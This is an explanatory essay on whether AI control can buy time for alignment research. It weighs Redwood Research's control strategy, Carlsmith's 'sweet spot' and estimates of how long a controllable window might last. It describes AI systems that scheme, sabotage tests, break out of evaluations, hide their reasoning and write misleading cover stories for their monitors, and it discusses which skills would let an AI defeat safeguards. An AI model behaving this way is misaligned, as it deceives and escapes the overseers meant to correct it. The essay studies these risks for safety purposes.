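# Does AI control buy time for alignment research, or only postpone the hard problem?

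## AI control, alignment and the research lag

AI control is the practice of using an AI system that its developers do not trust, behind safeguards that should prevent a catastrophe even if the system is misaligned and tries to get around them. It differs from alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, so that they can trust it without restraining it.

Few defenders of control see it as permanent. They value it mostly because it might let people use powerful but untrusted AI to make progress on alignment before even more powerful AI arrives. Critics answer that this only postpones the harder problem of alignment.

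### Two lines of defense

Control researchers worry mainly about scheming, in which an AI appears cooperative while covertly and strategically pursuing aims its developers would reject. Scheming was once a matter for thought experiments but no longer is, according to *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* by Hobbhahn (2026), who heads Apollo Research, which studies scheming in current models.

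A program that miscalculates tax bills will tend to do so in testing too, but a scheming AI would have a reason to behave well when tested. In January 2024, the nonprofit Redwood Research set out the control strategy in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, which warns that such an AI might also sabotage the experiments that could expose it. Redwood distinguishes two lines of defense: alignment, which means making sure that the model is not scheming, and control, which means making sure that people are safe even if it is, because it cannot defeat the safeguards. A scheming AI can then cause a catastrophe only if both fail.

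Redwood's analogy comes from corporate security. Companies that take security seriously assume that an employee may be compromised, work out what that person could attempt, and set up safeguards so that the attempt would probably fail. They do this because proving that every employee is honest is too hard. For example, a bank can require two signatures on a large transfer without knowing whether either clerk is honest. Redwood wants AI companies to treat their most capable models the same way. The analogy is imperfect, since AI agents might act far faster and on a larger scale than any one rogue employee, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind has a plan to protect itself*.

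In Redwood's view, the great advantage of the second line is that people can check it. Current methods cannot settle whether a model is scheming, because that depends on its motives, and any good behavior a tester sees might be an act. Testers are much better at measuring whether a model is able to defeat a given set of safeguards, though their results are still rough. If testers put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1 percent, Redwood would take the true figure to be more like 5 to 20 percent, because the test itself may be flawed. The second line would be worth having even at those odds. If, for illustration, a model had a one in four chance of being a schemer, the overall risk from scheming would be between 1 and 5 percent, compared with as high as 25 percent without safeguards.

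Redwood itself says that control cannot work on an arbitrarily powerful AI. Control relies on humans and weaker, trusted AI systems to oversee a stronger model. Once that model is too far ahead of both, neither the safeguards nor the tests of those safeguards are reliable. The extreme case is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. Redwood expects that developers will at some point need methods that keep working as AI grows stronger, and it considers alignment the most obvious candidate. Defenders of control and their critics therefore agree that somebody must eventually solve alignment.

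### Why alignment research is behind

Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. Much of the difficulty is that the usual methods depend on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and training shifts the model toward the kind they rated highly. This works only as far as the raters can tell good work from bad. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it had no solution. It wrote that humans will not be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, so its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence.

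More than three years later, there is still none. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, the British government's AI Security Institute wrote, "Alignment is not solved." It was referring to current AI agents, not superintelligence. Developers cannot yet guarantee that these agents will always behave as intended, and agents have failed to do so in recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing.

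Capabilities have advanced faster than alignment research. Hobbhahn gives the example of one engineering task, speeding up the code that trains a small model, on which Anthropic's Claude achieved a threefold improvement in May 2025 and a 52-fold one in April 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, makes the general point that capabilities, deployment and revenues are all rising faster than people's ability to measure and manage the risks. Nobody can state in months how far alignment research lags behind the capabilities it has to make safe. Researchers can time a model's progress on a coding task, but they have no agreed measure of how much of the alignment problem remains, so a claim that the lag is growing rests on expert judgment.

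People more often raise the speed of AI as a problem for lawmakers, but it is also a problem for slow technical research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for proof may leave the public exposed. Similarly, if dangerous systems are three years away, a theory of alignment that takes fifteen years to work out will arrive too late, as would a treaty that takes fifteen years to negotiate. More money does not necessarily speed up fundamental research, because one result often depends on another. In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years, until the summer of 2027, to solve the core technical problems.

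The time available may be short, but how short is uncertain. Several speakers at ControlConf, the annual conference on AI control, used dates from one forecasting model. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), a report by the research organization FAR.AI, lists them as mid-2028 for an automated coder, early 2029 for a superintelligent AI researcher and mid-2029 for superintelligence in general. These are 25th-percentile estimates, so under the model each system has about a three-in-four chance of arriving later than its date or never, but the one-in-four chance that it arrives by then is high enough to matter for planning.

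When advanced AI seemed decades away, it made sense to study fully superintelligent systems and look for a deep solution. As expected timelines shortened, attention turned to the first dangerous systems. These will probably fall well short of superintelligence and resemble current systems in how companies build them, so researchers can prepare for them using existing models. Redwood thought that safeguards for such systems required no fundamental breakthrough. In 2024 it judged work on control much more tractable than work on alignment for reducing the risk from schemers within the following eight years. AI safety as a whole has also turned toward near-term, concrete work. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who once led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, says that the field used to consist largely of theorizing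 and persuasion but now has plenty of well-defined projects for newcomers.

### Origins

Karnofsky had named this way of thinking "nearcasting" in 2022. It means answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI, which would dramatically speed up science and technology, arrives soon and in a world otherwise much like today's. His example was an imaginary company, Magma, that could build such an AI within about a year and could hold it back for 6 to 24 months on safety grounds without a less careful competitor getting there first. Karnofsky did not offer this as the most likely future, and he expected any nearcast to look silly in places with hindsight. He argued for nearcasting because of the stakes if transformative AI does come soon. In that case the assumptions will roughly fit, and people will have very little time to think once it is in sight.

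One possible use of Magma's AI was to align the next, stronger one. OpenAI adopted a similar plan the same year. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), the company said an indefinitely scalable solution to alignment would be very difficult to find and set itself the more modest goal of building a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than humans can. Human researchers would gradually shift from producing the research to reviewing it. OpenAI believed this would work because evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it".

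In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to carry out the plan. The team was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured up to then. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left, and OpenAI disbanded it and passed its work to other groups, Quartz reported. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it had never received anything close to the promised share.

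OpenAI pointed out a weakness in its 2022 plan. The least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless they were properly aligned. Researchers would then need an aligned AI to find out how to align one.

Control offers a way out of the circle. In December 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research published *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*, which Redwood's *Reading List* describes as the original paper on the subject. It showed, in a simple programming setting, how to test whether a set of safeguards holds against a model that tries to defeat them. Redwood set out the strategy in its January 2024 essay. It adopted Karnofsky's list of jobs that a company like Magma might give its AI, including alignment research, computer security and enforcing agreements between developers, but said it would replace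 "aligned" with "safe" in most places. The AI doing this work would have to be useful and unable to do catastrophic harm, but it would not have to share its developers' aims.

### Control in 2026

FAR.AI and Redwood held the second ControlConf in April 2026, with 200 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. FAR.AI reports that over the previous year, control had gone from a topic researchers discussed to one the leading companies were putting into practice. OpenAI was monitoring the coding agents it uses internally, and had found various kinds of misbehavior but no scheming. Anthropic had let David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks attacking part of its internal monitoring and security.

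The hosts of a conference have an interest in the success of its subject, but the companies' own announcements support their account. In June 2026 Google DeepMind published an "AI Control Roadmap". Shah and Flynn (2026) explain in *Securing the future of AI agents* that the company keeps alignment as its primary defense and adds a layer of security that treats its internal agents as potentially misaligned, much as a firm would treat a possible rogue employee who already has access to the office. The analogy is Redwood's, and a large developer now uses it in its security planning. Rohin Shah, who leads a safety and alignment team at the company, explained the reasoning to Kahn with a question: if alignment fails, "how can we mitigate harm anyway?"

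After AI agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems in the summer of 2026, developers quickly tightened containment. But Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities. By November, AI systems that monitor other AI systems had become the main form of oversight for agents working inside these companies, according to monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*.

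So far, though, there has been little chance to test control against the AI it assumes, one that deliberately tries to subvert oversight. Google DeepMind had run a prototype monitor over a million coding tasks by June, and Shah and Flynn report that most of the events it flagged came from agents that misread an instruction or went too far in trying to finish a job. The main speakers at ControlConf came close to a consensus that most of the risk is still to come. One talk also raised the possibility that the main constraint is now how much capability companies will give up for safety, rather than a shortage of safety techniques.

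### The dispute

The case for control rests on an expected window in which AI is transformatively useful but people can still control it. Such AI could substantially cut the risk from later AI, chiefly by speeding up research many times over. Defenders hope that alignment research done in this window will close the lag. Critics doubt that the window will last long enough, and Redwood itself allows that a company building stronger AI as fast as it can might pass through it in less than a year. They also doubt that companies would use the time for alignment when the same AI could improve their products or their next model. Finally, they question whether people can judge alignment research more easily than they can produce it, as OpenAI's plan assumed. If they cannot, AI may produce research that looks right but is wrong, a danger that the alignment researcher John Wentworth considers more serious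 than scheming. Developers may then rely on that research to build a superintelligence.

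## The argument that control buys time

The defense of control as a way of buying time depends on six premises:

1. The first transformatively useful AI will be dangerous if people use it without safeguards.
2. People will still be able to control it.
3. Developers will stay in the range where AI is both useful and controllable for long enough.
4. They will spend the AI's labor on alignment.
5. People will be able to tell good results from bad ones.
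6. The results will be good enough for developers to go beyond control.

Premise 1 explains why control is needed. If it were false, developers could put the AI to work on alignment without special safeguards. The other five must all hold, at least in part, for the plan to work. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent. This figure somewhat understates the plan's chances, because most of the premises can be partly true. Developers who spend a fifth of their AI labor on alignment, for example, will still get some research from it. But strength in one premise does not always make up for failure in another, since two extra years would achieve little if nobody could tell good research from bad.

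Later sections test premises 3 to 6, which depend largely on how companies and researchers behave. Premises 1 and 2 are mostly about what the AI can do, and new evidence on both appeared in 2026.

### What "buying time" can mean

People use "buying time" in three senses. It can mean getting more research done each month. If AI makes alignment researchers 30 times as productive, for example, they do 30 months' work in one. It can also mean preventing a misaligned AI from causing an early catastrophe that cuts the research short. Or it can mean delaying the arrival of uncontrollable AI, which is too capable for any practical safeguards to hold.

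Control adds calendar time only if it delays the arrival of more capable AI. A student with an essay due on Friday can write faster and avoid falling ill, but needs an extension to get more time before the deadline.

Faster research may be worth as much as an extension, as long as the deadline doesn't move. But the same AI can also speed up work on the next, more dangerous model. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes two feedback loops. In the first, AI labor makes AI more capable, which improves the AI labor. In the second, AI labor improves people's ability to handle AI safely, which lets them safely use more capable AI. The second loop has to outpace the first or restrain it. Carlsmith worries that AI will be able to automate capabilities research much earlier than it can help with safety. In that case, alignment researchers could get more done each month and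 still fall further behind.

Control does not postpone anything by itself. One contributor to the online discussion *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?* describes a plan in which delay is a separate step. Safety-minded people at an AI company would apply control along with their best attempts at alignment. Once they had transformatively useful AI, they would hold off on building more capable systems for as long as they could, and use the AI they had to work out how to move beyond that stage. Carlsmith calls holding off "capability restraint" and devotes a later essay to it, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

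Control can still help delay uncontrollable AI indirectly. Whether people can control an AI depends on their safeguards as well as on the AI, so better safeguards raise the level of capability at which control fails. If they raise it by six months' worth of capability progress, uncontrollable AI arrives six months later even if nobody slows down. Control may also make it easier to agree on where to stop. Redwood Research argues that a rule against building uncontrollable AI should be somewhat clearer than some other standards, because testers can measure control fairly well. Such a rule would only help with developers who are willing to follow it.

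### Dangerous, useful and uncontrollable

Redwood's argument for the first two premises compares three levels of capability. An AI is "very dangerous" if it could cause an existential catastrophe without countermeasures. It is "transformatively useful" if it could substantially reduce the risk from later AI, probably by speeding up research and some other tasks, perhaps by a factor of 30. It is "uncontrollable" if it is so good at evading safeguards, or at sabotaging tests of them, that controlling it is infeasible. An uncontrollable AI could still be safe, but only for a reason other than control, such as being aligned.

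Redwood expects AI to become both very dangerous and transformatively useful before it becomes uncontrollable. The stretch in between is the window.

The claim that useful AI will also be dangerous follows from the jobs people would give it. Karnofsky's list of these jobs includes alignment research, computer security, enforcing agreements, and ordinary commercial work, the last so that any misaligned AI at large would face competition for money and influence. AI could also look for signs of misaligned AI and obstruct it, and advise people on the overall strategic situation.

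An AI that could drastically speed up all of this would need broad knowledge and an understanding of its own situation. It would have to make complicated plans, write software, reason about research and communicate well. Redwood thinks an AI with those abilities could probably also survive and spread on its own, gaining money and influence, because the two kinds of task seem about equally hard. Some of the skills are the same, such as finding security holes, which is useful for both patching software and breaking into it.

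Premise 1 looks sound on the evidence from 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. That is far from an existential catastrophe, but the agents were probably not transformatively useful yet either. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expects AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031. So some of the danger seems to have arrived well before the main benefit.

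The premise could still fail if developers got the same work from AI that does not pursue goals, such as a tool that only answers questions. Carlsmith points out that an AI without the capacities of an agent has no option to disempower anyone. But companies are building agents, and most of the jobs on Karnofsky's list seem to require them.

### Carlsmith's "sweet spot"

Carlsmith calls much the same window the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". AI in the sweet spot is capable enough to radically improve what he calls the security factors (safety progress, the ability to evaluate risks, and capability restraint), but has no realistic option of disempowering humanity, given the countermeasures in place. In the strategy he outlines, developers reach the sweet spot, stay there as long as possible, learn to get the AI's best safety work out of it, and have it do a great deal of that work. The last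 step is "Hopefully things are a lot better after that."

Carlsmith allows for more than one sweet spot. AI might be able to help companies or governments coordinate before it is good enough to do alignment research. He also sees an argument for waiting to slow down until AI reaches the sweet spot. If developers can only slow down for a limited time, a month of delay is more useful then, because advanced AI can do work that today falls mostly to humans. He does not consider this argument decisive. An early slowdown might make later ones easier by giving people practice, and he thinks people are right to be skeptical of a plan to race to the brink of danger and then slow down.

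Carlsmith calls the range beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people are relying on it to choose not to. AI labor can still help with safety there, but only if researchers have already learned enough about shaping an AI's motives. He expects superintelligent agents to be in this zone because he doubts people could keep them safe purely by restricting their options.

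Carlsmith is less confident than Redwood, and thinks it unclear whether people will be able to benefit from such a window, especially for long. There may be no sweet spot if AI can disempower humanity by the time it becomes radically useful. Connor Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith cites, go further and argue that plans of this kind get the order wrong because alignment has to come first. Control is meant to remove that requirement, so whether the objection succeeds depends on premise 2. Carlsmith replies to Leahy and colleagues that on current evidence it would be "extremely foolish" to give up on AI labor before making a serious effort to use it well.

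### Why useful AI might still be controllable

Redwood thinks that AI about as capable as top human scientists would probably be transformatively useful, because developers could run a huge number of copies cheaply and at high speed. Control would be at serious risk of failing if the AI were instead "qualitatively wildly superhuman" at something dangerous. Redwood counts an AI as this capable only if it can do something that a team of people could not do even with months of work and good tools, or produce something whose workings such a team could not understand.

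In most fields, even wildly superhuman ability would be harmless. A program that plays Go in ways no human understands cannot use that skill to escape from a server. The main exceptions on Redwood's list are hacking, persuasion, and the manipulation of scientific results or conceptual arguments. An AI with that level of ability in one of these could probably defeat its safeguards. Tests of the safeguards might also fail, because testers would struggle to measure or imitate an ability so far beyond their own.

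Redwood thought this would probably not happen early on, for two main reasons. It expected skill in these fields to rise roughly in step with general ability, as long as developers did not train AI disproportionately on them. It also observed that the language models of January 2024 had strengths and weaknesses broadly similar to those of people. But it had few examples to go on, and it named this as one of its main uncertainties about whether control would work.

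An AI without such a skill would be in a weak position against a careful developer. It could not easily tell a real opportunity from a test, and it could not practice, because a failed attempt might expose it. Redwood concedes that its confidence on this point is hard to justify briefly, since it comes from thinking through many separate cases. Redwood also assumes that companies will treat control as a core priority and commit resources to it. It guesses that control might take 10 percent of a company's resources by the time AI has doubled the speed of the company's work.

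### The evidence of 2026

Redwood wrote in 2024 that language models did not seem particularly good at persuasion compared with science. They have since become very good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 participants for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, each participant could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

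This persuasion is superhuman, but it does not appear to be wildly superhuman in Redwood's sense. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Redwood considers superhuman speed and quantity more manageable than superhuman quality. An AI's overseers could limit how much it writes to them and take their time considering it, although this would give up some of the speed that makes AI useful.

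Less reassuringly, participants in the same experiments were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. The effects on opinion had mostly faded 5 to 10 months later, but a scheming AI might only need to persuade a reviewer for long enough to get one action approved. Trained reviewers who knew that an AI might be misleading them would presumably be harder to fool than the participants, who were members of the public having short conversations about policy, but the experiments did not test this.

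The evidence on hacking is closer to Redwood's condition. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that secure the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and were there from the start, so human cryptographers had apparently missed them, or at least had not published them. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards.

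If AI did most of the work, it succeeded where experts had failed with far more than a few months to try. But the companies are withholding their methods and the exact timing, so outsiders cannot tell how much the models contributed or how long they took. Redwood is concerned about an AI that could do such a thing without people noticing the effort. People also evidently understood these weaknesses, once found, well enough to say which standards were unaffected. A flaw in a cipher does not by itself let an AI get past its monitors, but it matters for control because the safeguards around an AI are computer systems that need to be secure. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models, and they are adding safeguards to keep their internal models from helping to develop such attacks.

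The most direct evidence about containment, and the hardest to assess, is a November 24 Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates, Mills reported that the two companies' internal models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models. According to Mills, these models do not yet far surpass humans in virtually every field, so the containment problem has started well short of superintelligence.

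If the report is right, premise 2 is more doubtful than it was. But a model that is not under control may still be controllable, and Redwood's criterion is whether a company could control it with a serious effort. Mills gives few details of the tests, so readers cannot tell whether the models beat the best safeguards anyone could build or only the ones the companies had. In the second case, the tests served their purpose by finding weaknesses that the companies can work on. Much of the debate Mills describes is also about releasing models to the public, which raises misuse problems that do not arise in the same way when a company uses a model internally.

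Mills also reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. This matters even if no model is wildly superhuman at anything dangerous. Redwood named long stretches of reasoning that people cannot read as one of the main reasons the first transformatively useful AI might be uncontrollable. It thought control could probably handle a substantial amount of such reasoning, but that it would make monitoring harder and give an AI more room to plan.

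Redwood's argument that AI has roughly human strengths and weaknesses also grew weaker over the year. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Yet if Greenblatt's forecast is right, AI is still years away from fully automating AI research. People can check a proof, so superhuman mathematics is not dangerous in itself. But cryptography is built on mathematics, and progress in a harmless field may carry over into a dangerous one before AI becomes transformatively useful.

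There is less evidence on whether AI can manipulate scientific results and arguments. The persuasion experiments suggest that laypeople often miss false claims, but they did not involve scientists reviewing research. Of the three skills, this one is the most closely connected to the plan, because people would be asking the AI to produce alignment research.

Premise 2 is still plausible for a developer that takes control seriously. None of this evidence shows that an AI is wildly superhuman at hacking, persuasion or scientific manipulation. But AI is much closer to that point than it was in January 2024, and it has not yet delivered the thirtyfold acceleration that would make the danger worth accepting.

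### Benefits that need no window

Control would have some value even if no company ever used AI for alignment research. A company that puts all its AI labor into products still benefits if its safeguards stop an agent from copying itself to an outside server or sabotaging another team's work. Companies can have this benefit now, because it does not require the AI to be transformatively useful. Redwood recommended in 2024 that companies practice control on the models they already had, while those models were too weak to resist much and control took little effort.

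Safeguards can also catch a misaligned model in the act. Redwood counts this as a success in itself, so it defines the goal as preventing a scheming AI from causing a catastrophe before people catch it. Researchers who have caught one no longer have to argue from theory about whether models scheme. They can study that model and use tests and remedies that were not available while scheming was only a suspicion.

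Redwood thinks that a clear case would also make developers far more likely to shut down until they had a credible solution, although that depends on how companies and governments respond to warnings. If they did shut down, catching the model would have delayed uncontrollable AI, even if the model had never done any useful alignment research.

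## How long the window would last

Premise 3 requires developers to stay long enough in the range where AI is both transformatively useful and controllable. How long they could stay there depends on both the technology and their own choices. The published estimates are rough guesses.

In its 2024 essay, Redwood Research thought the window was reasonably likely to be too short, perhaps six months or a year, if a company builds more powerful AI as fast as it can. If developers hold back, Redwood thought they could plausibly delay uncontrollable AI for at least several years, which could be enough time.

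Part of this hope comes from a guess about competition. Redwood expected a small group of leading developers to reach transformatively useful AI one to three years before other developers could create a large risk of their own. The leaders could spend those years using AI they can control, without building anything stronger. The one to three years is therefore an estimate of the leaders' head start over other developers, and AI could go from useful to uncontrollable much faster than that if nobody holds back.

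### How long the research would take

Redwood gave an example, with made-up numbers, of how much research might fit into a window. In it, a company needs 3 months to set up control and its other safety measures, and without AI it would need 30 years of research to make all earlier work obsolete. If AI makes research 30 times as fast, the research takes one year, and the company finishes after 1 year and 3 months. If AI makes research 3,000 times as fast, the research takes about four days, but the company still needs the 3 months of setup.

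In general, the total time is

T = S + W/s

where S is the setup time, W is the time the research would take without AI, and s is the speed-up. This is a form of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing according to which speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part took.

Redwood used the example to argue against rushing to build stronger AI. Going from a 30-fold to a 3,000-fold speed-up saves about a year, but the AI that provides the larger speed-up might be far more dangerous.

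The example looks less favorable with other inputs. With a 5-fold speed-up, the same research takes 6 years and the whole plan 6 years and 3 months. AI may also be unable to speed up some of the research, such as an experiment that has to run for months or a decision that people insist on thinking over. If this is true of a tenth of the 30 years, a 30-fold speed-up shortens only the other 27. The table shows the results, using only illustrative inputs.

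| Speed-up | Work that AI cannot speed up | Research time | Total, with 3 months of setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 6 years | 6 years 3 months |
| 30 | none | 1 year | 1 year 3 months |
| 30 | one tenth | 3 years 11 months | 4 years 2 months |
| 3,000 | none | 4 days | just over 3 months |
| 3,000 | one tenth | 3 years | 3 years 3 months |

The research would fit into the time Redwood hopes the leaders can hold back if it takes 1 year and 3 months in total, but not if it takes more than 4 years, even though only a tenth of the work can't be sped up. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for alignment, or how much of the work has to happen at human speed.

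### When capabilities speed up too

These sums leave out what happens to the deadline, which comes sooner if the same AI also speeds up work on the next model.

Let G be the capability work that separates transformatively useful AI from uncontrollable AI, measured in years at the pace people would manage without AI. If AI makes this work s times as fast, the window lasts G/s years. If it speeds up alignment research by the same factor, developers finish in time only if

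S + W/s ≤ G/s

Multiplying both sides by s gives

W + S·s ≤ G

The comparison between W and G does not depend on the speed-up. If alignment needs more work than capabilities do, speeding up both equally will not get alignment finished first. This is also true if AI becomes faster during the window, as long as both kinds of research benefit equally.

The speed-up still matters in one way, because it makes the setup time more harmful. While alignment work waits three months for a company's safeguards, accelerated capability work continues. Suppose alignment needs 2 years of work and capabilities need 3. Without any acceleration, alignment finishes after 2 years and 3 months, with 9 months to spare. With a 4-fold speed-up, both finish after 9 months. With a 30-fold speed-up, the window lasts about five weeks and closes before the safeguards are ready. Companies can avoid this loss by setting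 up control before the window opens, which is a further reason to practice on weaker models.

Equal acceleration therefore leaves the lag in place. To close it, developers need faster progress on alignment than on capabilities, or deliberate delay.

Alignment research might have to speed up much more than capability research. Suppose alignment needs 30 years of work, as Redwood estimates, and capabilities again need 3. If AI speeds up alignment research 30-fold, developers need a window of 1 year and 3 months. They get that long only if capability research speeds up by no more than a factor of 2.4. Whether it stays within that limit depends on how well AI suits each kind of research and how companies divide AI labor between them.

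If both speed up equally, developers have to make up the difference by delaying. The delay they need is

D = S + (W − G)/s

With the same illustrative numbers, developers would need to hold off for more than 27 years without any AI speed-up, about 5 years and 8 months with a 5-fold speed-up, and about 14 months with a 30-fold one. A speed-up would not close the lag unless developers actually held off, but it would greatly shorten the delay needed. This is the best argument for control in the calculation, because control is meant to let developers use fast but untrusted AI during that delay.

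### What METR's time horizons measure

The evidence about the speed of AI progress is much better now than it was in 2024, but none of it directly measures how long the window would last.

METR's 50 percent time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete. It is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, on which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for two hours. The experts come to each task without much background, like a new hire or a freelancer.

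*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold in one year and about a thousandfold in three. Unless developers slow down, the window would last three years only if safeguards still worked after a thousandfold increase. Nobody knows how much the horizon can grow before AI becomes uncontrollable.

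The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times are systematically wrong.

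METR's tasks may not resemble real research. Most of the original ones come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published about how their staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the time horizons estimated from the trend are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's trend predict. If real work is the better guide, transformatively useful AI is further off than METR's chart suggests, and the window may last longer once it opens.

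The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found, however, that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

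AI tends to improve fastest at work where a computer can check success, because that is where developers can most easily use reinforcement learning. Much of capability research is like this, since a model either scores higher on a benchmark or does not. If alignment research depends more on judgment, AI will speed it up less, and it will fall further behind capability research.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

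The second piece of evidence concerns the speed of capability research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is based on more than eleven weeks of work at the company by METR's staff, who interviewed employees and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

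Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or to 3. METR's main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports the conclusion.

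METR's study comes close to measuring how much AI speeds up capability work, but it doesn't measure how much work there is to do. Suppose that getting from useful AI to uncontrollable AI would take 2 years at the pace before AI sped up the work. The window would then last about 18 months if progress stayed 1.3 times as fast, one year if it stayed twice as fast, and 8 months if it stayed 3 times as fast. If it would take 6 years at the original pace, each of these windows would be three times as long.

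A doubling of progress also implies a much larger boost to researchers' labor. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the algorithms that use that power. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the boost to labor has to be the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress, so between 4-fold and 9-fold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore puts the current boost at roughly 10-fold, with a great deal of uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12-fold.

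This matters for Redwood's example, which assumes that research itself goes 30 times as fast. If alignment research needs experiments as much as capability research does, that speedup would require a 900-fold boost to labor under Cotra's simple model. The present 10-fold boost would make research only about 3 times as fast, so 30 years of research would take almost 10 years.

The same reasoning offers some hope, because alignment research may need less computing power than capability research. If a kind of alignment work depends almost entirely on labor, a 10-fold boost could make it nearly 10 times as fast while capabilities progress at only twice their old rate. An advantage like that would close the lag. But AI would have to be as good at alignment research as it is at capability research, and METR's results on tasks that need judgment are a reason to doubt that.

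### Anthropic's threshold

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. According to Cotra, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall capability progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than, say, faster growth in computing power.

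In an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty and gave a central estimate just below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

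On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. It changed its position in a securities filing the next day. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying that it based the decision "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not base the decision on what it had observed from current models. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and it concerns the pace of progress. A company could pass this threshold long before its AI becomes transformatively useful, and passing it does not show whether the company's safeguards still work.

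### Forecasts of full automation

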